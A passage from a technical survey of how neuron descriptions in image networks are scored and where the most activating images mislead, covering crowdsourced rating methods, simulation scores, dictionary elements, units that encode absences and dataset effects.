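Testing on top images mixed with random ones fails for a related reason. The description "Dalmatians and leopards" might fit 100 images, of which only the 50 Dalmatians activate the unit. But a sample of 25 top images and 25 random ones would include a leopard only about 2.5% of the time, so the description would usually get a perfect score. Even "animal" would typically have a correlation of about 0.65.

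When real descriptions are too broad, the extra labels they cover are rarely random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real categories, replacing each class with the next broader one in the WordNet hierarchy. They describe the results as essentially identical. The same scores passed and failed, but some of the failing ones did much better. The AUC, for example, fell for 52% of units, compared with 17% in the original test.

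A score can pass both tests and still be a poor one. Adding 1 to every activation does not change what a unit responds to, but in one experiment it left cosine similarity unable to identify the right description. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the mean. Correlation was also the best of the scores tested at picking out the correct description of units whose concept was known. Most of those units were in output layers, so the result may not carry over to units deeper inside a network.

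Tests that generate images from a description, such as *CoSy*, treat the generated images as showing the concept and all the ordinary photographs as not showing it, though some do. Their lists of matching images are therefore always incomplete, and they need a score that missing labels don't affect. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating precision from generated images and recall from human ratings of the top images, then combining the two into an F1 score.

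### Linear Explanations and simulated activations

Low and medium activations would matter less if a unit affected the network's output only when it was strongly active. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested whether this was true by setting each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero and measuring how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image.

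| Most activating images included | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images accounts for about nine times as much of the effect as an average image, but together they account for very little of it. Setting a channel to zero also removes its average output, which the rest of the network was trained with. Some of the effect on ordinary images may come from losing that average rather than from losing anything the channel detects.

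Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is to describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, chosen to predict its activation on every image:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(t_i\mid x)$$

Here $P(t_i\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows concept $t_i$, and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. The probabilities come either from dataset labels or from SigLIP, whose estimates the researchers adjusted to match labelled data. The method, called Linear Explanations, first fits weights for thousands of concepts while penalising large weights. It then builds a short description by adding one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would barely improve the predictions.

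The description of one ResNet-50 channel begins with snowmobiles, skis and sleds, which produce the highest activations. The channel also responds to dog-like animals, but at lower activations, so methods that use only the top images miss them.

Oikarinen and Weng scored descriptions by adapting *simulation*, a method from research on language models. A simulator model uses the description to predict the unit's activation for new inputs, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They used SigLIP as the simulator and tested each description on 10,000 images. In the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.19. Linear Explanations averaged 0.29 when written from labels and 0.38 when written with SigLIP, though a correlation of 0.38 explains only about 14% of the variance in activations.

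A stricter version of the test replaces the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's loss changes. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The best method scored 0.07, so by this measure even a description of several concepts is a poor substitute for the unit.

### Ratings from people at lower cost

SigLIP may label images incorrectly, so human labels are useful, but collecting them is expensive. In their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having three workers label all 50,000 validation images for one description would cost about $600. They wanted to score 1,000 descriptions, from five methods applied to 100 units in each of two networks.

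Labelling a small random sample doesn't work for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show Dalmatians, about 91% of random samples of 90 images contain none. The researchers instead used *importance sampling*, which draws the most informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The probability of drawing image $i$ was

$$q_i\propto\big|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i^{\,\text{SigLIP}}+0.001\big|$$

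where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\bar c_i^{\,\text{SigLIP}}$ is SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This favours images with extreme activations for which SigLIP has a clear opinion. The correction divides each image's contribution by its probability of being drawn, so an image that is 20 times as likely to appear counts one-twentieth as much. Mixing top and random images without such a correction is what fails the extra labels test. Importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

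Workers also make mistakes. In a trial with five units that had clear concepts, such as lizards, 13% of ratings were wrong. If one worker with that error rate labelled all 50,000 images for Dalmatians, the worker would correctly report a Dalmatian in about 44 images and wrongly report one in about 6,500. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the concept was present and updating it with each worker's answer. With a prior of 1% for every image, two positive answers raise the probability to only 31%, so two mistaken answers are not enough to make the concept likely.

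They also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior. This took about one-fifth as many ratings as other ways of combining them to reach the same accuracy. Each description needed two ratings for each of 90 images, at 0.4 cents per rating, for a total of $720. The researchers estimate that uniform sampling and ordinary pooling would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy. At $720, the expected error in an individual correlation was still about 12% with SigLIP's prior and 16% with the uniform one.

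To keep the comparison fair, each method could use only one concept per unit. The table shows average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ViT-B/16, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
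| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

The two methods that rely on language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better on average than INVERT, which chooses from a list of labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these two methods produce overly specific descriptions because they focus on the most activating images, and that the quality of the descriptions varies more from unit to unit. MAIA used GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1, so the result is weak evidence about what current models could do.

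Linear Explanations also had an advantage because it chooses its concept to predict activations across the whole dataset, which is close to what the study measured. That is a good reason to use it to predict activations, but it makes the win less surprising.

### Whether SigLIP favours the winner

SigLIP had a part in almost every stage of the crowdsourced study. It produced the winning descriptions, helped choose which five methods to test, selected the images that workers saw, and supplied the prior in half the results. If it represented a word wrongly, the same error could affect both the description and the score. Oikarinen and Weng had warned against this and used different SigLIP models for writing descriptions and simulating activations, but the crowdsourced study used one model throughout.

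The SigLIP prior can outweigh the workers' answers. If SigLIP gives a concept the highest prior probability the method allows, the final probability that the concept is present is still 96% after both workers say it is absent. If the workers disagree, their answers cancel out and the final probability equals SigLIP's estimate. The average of 0.195 therefore depends on SigLIP's estimates as well as the workers' answers.

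The uniform-prior columns are a better test, and Linear Explanations still comes first in both networks. It leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.028 in each, a modest and somewhat uncertain lead given standard errors of 0.011 to 0.018 on the individual scores. The SigLIP prior does not seem to have favoured Linear Explanations in particular, since it raised Linear Explanations' average by 36%, CLIP-Dissect's by 35% and INVERT's by 40%.

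The uniform-prior columns still use images selected by SigLIP. The correction removes the resulting bias on average over many samples, but a single sample of 90 images can easily miss photographs in which SigLIP failed to detect the concept. Such errors are most likely to inflate the score of a description that SigLIP also selected.

The researchers left the version of Linear Explanations that uses dataset labels out of the human study, although it would have been the best control. In their automated scoring with one concept per unit, this version scored 0.179 on ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.190, and 0.270 on the transformer, far above CLIP-Dissect's 0.185. Fitting the whole range of activations therefore seems to help on the transformer even without using SigLIP to generate the explanations. On ResNet-50, the advantage may depend on SigLIP or on the larger vocabulary it makes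 possible.

The order of the other methods is less certain. Describe-and-Dissect came second on ResNet-50 with the uniform prior and last on the transformer. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who did not test Linear Explanations, also compared methods by correlation with SigLIP's judgments. They found Describe-and-Dissect second to LINE and ahead of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Their correlations were several times lower than those in the crowdsourced study, even for the same method on a ResNet-50, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

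### When the top images may be enough

The main argument for using only the top images is that raters can judge 15 of them in a few seconds, and each is more informative about the unit than an average image. Oikarinen and colleagues also concede that language-model methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because the top images can more fully describe features that respond to only one thing.

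This is plausible for writing descriptions, because if a feature is active on only 150 images and responds to a single thing, its top 100 images show most of what activates it. But top images are not enough for scoring descriptions. The Dalmatian unit responds only to Dalmatians, so its top images all fit the description "animal" and cannot show that it is too broad.

Someone who had checked "animal" against the top images could fix much of this by also picking 20 other photographs of animals and looking up the unit's activations for them. About 95% of the time, none of the 20 would activate the unit. This check doesn't require a large rating study, but it needs a reliable way to find images that fit the description.

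A correlation over the whole dataset also has limits. A score of 0.2 does not show whether the description fails on the strongest images, the weakest or all of them. If a unit's weaker activations follow no nameable pattern, even a description that captures its strongest response perfectly will score poorly. Recall on the top images and correlation over the whole range measure different things, so it is useful to report both.

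### Simulation for sparse autoencoder features

Simulation can also test whether a description predicts where in an image a feature is active. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* uses a simulator built for this task, on the grounds that GPT-4o could not locate objects precisely enough. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* instead uses captions of the squares in each image.

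The study applied this method to three kinds of sparse autoencoder, on three networks and three datasets. The average scores, calculated from its results, differ widely:

| Type of autoencoder | Share of features active at once | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.28–0.43 |
| Penalty on total activity | 50% | 0.26 | 0.15–0.35 |
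| Top-K, which keeps only the most active features | 20% | 0.08 | 0.02–0.16 |

The sparsest type did best, which fits the idea that the top images can describe specific features well. But the least sparse type came second, so sparsity alone does not explain the ranking. The researchers also tested only features that were active fairly often and had high average activations, which excluded the rare features for which the top images might be most informative.

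In a check of the method against people, the language model's scores on 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with those of survey participants. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

A larger problem is that the test mixed top-activating images with random ones, which barely penalises broad descriptions. The researchers note that most of the common terms in the generated descriptions were rather generic. The same language model wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations, so an error common to both steps could go unnoticed.

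Pooling squares from different images creates another shortcut. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) analyses the equivalent problem in language models, where the score pools words from different texts. A predictor that knows only each text's average activation, and nothing about individual words, scores exactly

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{total}}}}$$

where $V_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the activations of all the words, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance that remains when each word's activation is replaced by the average for its text. The same formula applies to squares in images. Suppose the squares average 5 in the top images and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each image. Predicting 5 for every square in a top image and 1 for every square in a random one would then score 0.71, without locating anything.

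In the vision study, the feature that responded equally to sky and a leaf shows how this could happen. The language model described it as responding to green vegetation, and the description still scored 0.76. In the published excerpt of the test, squares from the first image all have activations of 4 or 5, while those from the last have 1 or 2. A description that only distinguished these two images would get much of the score. Calculating the correlation for each image separately would show whether the description also predicts where in an image the feature is active.

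*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a segmentation model instead of captions. The model marks the parts of an image that fit the description, and the researchers compare them with the parts where the feature is active. They use 50,000 ImageNet images that were not used in writing the descriptions.

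## When extreme images give an incomplete or false picture

Once researchers have fixed how to compute a unit's activation, they can rank images by it without error, but people can still draw the wrong conclusions from the most and least activating images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that pictures of a unit's preferred input encourage people to assume that the pictures represent the unit's behaviour, that the unit handles a clearly defined part of the network's task, and that its behaviour is typical of the network. The first assumption can fail because nine photographs, for example, can be too few to represent a unit's behaviour.

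### Several facets of one unit

A unit can respond to a single concept that looks very different from one photograph to the next. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls these appearances facets. In a variant of AlexNet, for example, the output unit for "grocery store" responds to rows of produce, to a scene with a cashier and to a shopfront seen from the car park. If one facet accounts for 5% of a unit's top 200 images, nine images drawn at random from those 200 will miss it about 62% of the time.

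Feature visualization tends to blend the facets, for instance by trying to draw red and green peppers in the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues therefore make a separate picture for each facet:

1. They collect images for the unit. For a hidden unit, these are the 1,000 most activating of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For an output unit, they are the roughly 1,300 training images of its class.
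2. They record a layer's activations for each image and compress them to two numbers, so that images the network treats as similar lie close together on a map.
3. They use k-means to divide the map into clusters, usually ten.
4. They average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and start the optimization from that blurry average instead of from noise.

The first three steps also work for photographs. Showing an observer a few images from each cluster would make omitting a facet much less likely. The two-choice studies spread their reference images over ranks, which does not guarantee that every facet is included.

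A weakness of the method is that k-means returns ten clusters whether the unit has one facet or twenty. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and describe finding the true number as an open problem. For output units, the clusters also reflect the variety within the class, and the unit may respond to only part of that variety. One cluster of bell pepper images showed stuffed peppers, but the optimization did not reproduce them properly, perhaps because the unit responds little to the stuffing. Comparing the unit's average activation across clusters would help identify such cases.

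It can also be unclear whether a unit has several facets or several meanings. The synthetic image for one hidden unit looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the unit's top 15 photographs also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the unit might detect "something underwater", but two methods for tracing the activation back to the pixels did not settle the question.

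*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to automate this kind of judgment. The model receives a unit's top 20 images with heatmaps and determines whether a single feature explains them all. It cannot detect a second feature that first appears at rank 50, so its output may depend on how many images it receives.

### Neurons against dictionary features

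Clustering can sort a polysemantic unit's images by feature, but the unit's activation still does not indicate which feature is present. Another approach is to look for directions in activation space that each respond to one feature. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find such directions easier to understand than the original neurons.

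They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorization. If the rows of a matrix $A$ hold a layer's activations for different images, the method approximates it as

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction, called a dictionary element, and $Z$ records how much of each element an image contains. The researchers preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder because activations after a ReLU are never negative, and because its results depend less on training settings.

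For each neuron, they took its 300 most activating images and learned ten elements from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the element that was most often the strongest. They then built two-choice trials for the neuron and for its element from the same 2,900 validation images, the neuron's 2,500 most activating and 400 least activating. Each participant saw only neuron trials or only element trials.

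The first experiment used 80 neurons from ResNet-50. While running it, Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could solve some trials by sorting objects into categories. For the second experiment, they therefore chose minimal references with the same ImageNet labels as the maximal ones, or with labels from the same broader category. The third experiment repeated the second on VGG16, an older convolutional network. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 completed the experiments successfully.

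| Experiment | Network | Categories matched | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The margins of error are about 1.5 points, and all three differences are significant. Matching the categories widened the gap on ResNet-50 from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so the advantage of dictionary elements does not seem to come from easy category contrasts. But the researchers looked through the trials and judged that the matching had only partly removed the problem.

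The elements were also no less relevant to the networks' decisions than the neurons. ResNet-50's output was about equally sensitive to changes in elements and neurons, while VGG16's was slightly more sensitive to changes in elements.

The comparison still favours the elements in one way, because each covers only part of what its neuron responds to. If the method were applied to the GoogLeNet channel for cats and cars, the most common element might respond only to cats. People would probably find that element easier to understand than the channel, but they would learn nothing about the cars. The experiment therefore shows that a common component of a neuron's response is easier to understand than the whole mixture. Explaining the whole response would require testing the other nine elements too, and some of them may be much harder to understand. The experiment also leaves open how well people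 would do with elements learned from a layer's activations on a full dataset.

The networks compared differently depending on whether people judged neurons or elements. VGG16 and ResNet-50 did not differ significantly on neurons, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher on elements. ResNet-50's elements were also spread over more neurons, which the researchers take as a sign of greater superposition. This strengthens the concern about the nine-network study, which tested only single units, although two networks are too few to establish how often the choice matters.

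Colin and colleagues also report that the advantage of dictionary elements grows with depth. Scores for elements rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38, while the correlations for neurons were 0.09 and 0.24 and were not significant after correction. But two correlations do not necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not. The difference is not significant in either network, according to a rough calculation from these figures that treats the two sets of scores as independent.

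### Responses to what is missing

Some units become more active when something is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept $c$ in an image $x$ if adding the concept lowers the activation:

$$a(x \text{ with } c) < a(x \text{ without } c)$$

A network can produce this behaviour with a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, plus some other input that keeps the activation high when the concept is missing.

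The most activating images cannot reveal what suppresses a unit. If Border Collies activate a unit and Leonbergers suppress it, its most activating images will show Border Collies and no Leonbergers. They will also show no pianos, so a viewer cannot tell from these images that Leonbergers suppress the unit while pianos have no effect on it.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network trained to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. The most activating patches for the "no green pixel" output showed only pixels of other colours, while the green pixel appeared in the least activating patches.

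They then tested the last layer of three ImageNet networks before the classifier. For each unit, they took the 100 most activating images and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the unit most or least. The table shows average activations:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
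|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches lowered activations much more than random ones did. The difference was significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. Patches showing concepts that Compositional Explanations had labelled "NOT", as in "street AND NOT car", had no more effect than random patches. A "NOT" means that the concept and the unit's activation rarely overlap, which can happen even if the concept doesn't suppress the unit.

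These drops satisfy the definition, but they do not show that the patch weakened the unit's response to the rest of the picture. In the two convolutional networks, the activation is an average over positions, so strongly negative values in one corner lower it even if nothing else changes. For the transformer, the researchers used the lowest value at any position, which a patch alone can reduce.

The effect on the network's predictions is better evidence that absences matter. For each correctly classified image, the researchers found the most important unit in ResNet-50's last layer before the classifier and pasted that unit's eight least activating patches around the image's border. This changed the predicted class in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Much of that effect probably came from what the patches added, since a picture of a Leonberger is also evidence for the class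 "Leonberger". When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress units, the least activating patches changed 8.2% of predictions and random patches changed 3.5%. The test used patches for only one unit per image, so it may underestimate the total effect.

An experiment with photographs of skin lesions shows why missing a suppressor can matter in practice. Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then applied a common remedy, which is to penalise the network during training for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it still used the patch as evidence against malignancy. When they penalised this too, the network recognised 43% of malignant lesions with a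 patch. Someone who looked only at the top images for "malignant" would have seen lesions without patches and had no reason to suspect a problem.

The least activating images can reveal what suppresses a unit if researchers rank them by the unit's activation before the ReLU. Patches are more specific than whole photographs, but they still need interpretation. Hesse and colleagues found that the least activating patches of units important for one class often showed closely related classes. They illustrated this with three patches per unit, hand-picked from eight to show a single theme. For two of these units, the full set of eight showed several concepts, so a unit can be polysemantic in what suppresses it as well as in what activates it.

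### A different probing dataset

The extreme images can only come from the dataset that researchers search. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used *Network Dissection* to label 123 units of a scene classifier twice, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. Sixty units received very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

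The contents of the datasets could explain such a change. If a unit's activation is 10 for pool tables and 6 for horses, its top images will show pool tables in a dataset where pool tables are common, but may show horses in one where pool tables are rare. The datasets differ greatly in content, with dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the units might be polysemantic, but found that the label from one dataset usually scored below the method's cutoff on the other. The units could still be polysemantic, because a concept that is rare in a dataset, or that other concepts outrank, would score poorly even if the unit responded to it. The experiment also changed the available labels along with the images. *Network Dissection* can only assign labels that a dataset contains, so some units may have received a new label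 even though the same kind of image still activated them most.

Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023), in *Deephys*, avoided the problem with labels by comparing the top images directly. They trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. The top images for two of its units were pink 5s. The researchers then swapped the colours among the digits and ranked the images again. One unit still responded to 5s, while the other responded to a different digit that was now pink. The original images could not have distinguished the two units, because every 5 was pink and no other digit was.

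Changing the dataset does not always change a unit's apparent meaning. Sarkar and colleagues also compared how three units in a ResNet18 responded to ImageNet photographs and to sketches of the same classes. A unit for ancient buildings responded to ancient buildings in both, and its highest activation on a sketch was 87% of its highest on a photograph. The figure was 61% for a unit that responded to animals in water.

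Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. That choice is sensible for describing how a unit usually behaves, but it would have hidden the difference between the two pink-5 units. Finding out which property a unit depends on requires images in which properties that usually occur together appear separately.

Methods that need no labelled concepts make it easier to repeat the analysis on several datasets. *CLIP-Dissect*, for instance, accepts any collection of images, including unlabelled ones from the internet. Researchers can also check a result by pooling several datasets and counting how many contribute top-ranked examples. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for text, in response to an earlier finding that units in language models can seem to mean different things on different datasets.

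A narrow dataset can also make a unit look meaningless. Lad and colleagues point out that traditional studies of biological neurons used only hundreds or thousands of stimuli, and that neurons that seemed uninterpretable can show clear selectivity with more varied stimuli.

### No general guarantee

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a network processes feature visualizations the same way it processes photographs. They used output units of GoogLeNet, each of which corresponds to a known class, and compared the activations of different images in every earlier layer. The similarity between photographs of the same class served as the upper baseline, and the similarity between photographs of different classes served as the lower one. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, a visualization of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class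 as photographs of other classes were.

The researchers note that highly activating photographs would pass this check, because they are natural images and the network processes them that way. This is an advantage over synthetic images, but it is little evidence that people will interpret the photographs correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a function's extremes alone cannot guarantee good predictions of its other values. Suppose an observer knows that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has its minimum of 0 at the left end and its maximum of 1 at the right end. Two functions that fit are:

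$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x)$$

At $x = 0.5$, the first is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum. The observer has the same information in both cases and must make the same prediction, so the prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always answering 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. For any rule that predicts activations from the extremes, there are networks on which it does no better than always guessing the midpoint. No rule is guaranteed to identify correctly whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

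Showing more images does not solve the problem, since two functions can share the same ten highest points and still differ near them. The image that activates a unit most can also be unlike everything else the unit responds to. Leavitt and Morcos cite an example from Ferenc Huszár in which a unit responds to images of random noise, but a plain grey square activates it most. This can happen if the activation measures how probable an image is under the noise distribution. Plain grey is the most probable image, but a random sample will almost never look like it.

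The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is consistent with people's success in two-choice tests. Observers may do well because trained networks tend to behave as people expect, and because the queries in the standard test are also extreme images. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces units that would mislead an observer. A developer can build a network whose top images mislead, so an auditor should not rely on those images alone when the developer has a reason to hide something.

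The theorem also limits only what people can infer from the most and least activating images. Anyone who has the network can check a prediction about another image by computing the unit's activation for it.

The researchers expected simpler functions to be easier to interpret, and tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units that had human interpretability scores. They started from highly activating photographs, used optimization to raise the activation further, and measured how sharply the optimization path turned. Units whose paths were straighter early on tended to have higher human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and score. The correlation weakened when they included later steps. They call the evidence preliminary. A path's straightness near a few top photographs also cannot show how the unit behaves on the rest of the dataset.
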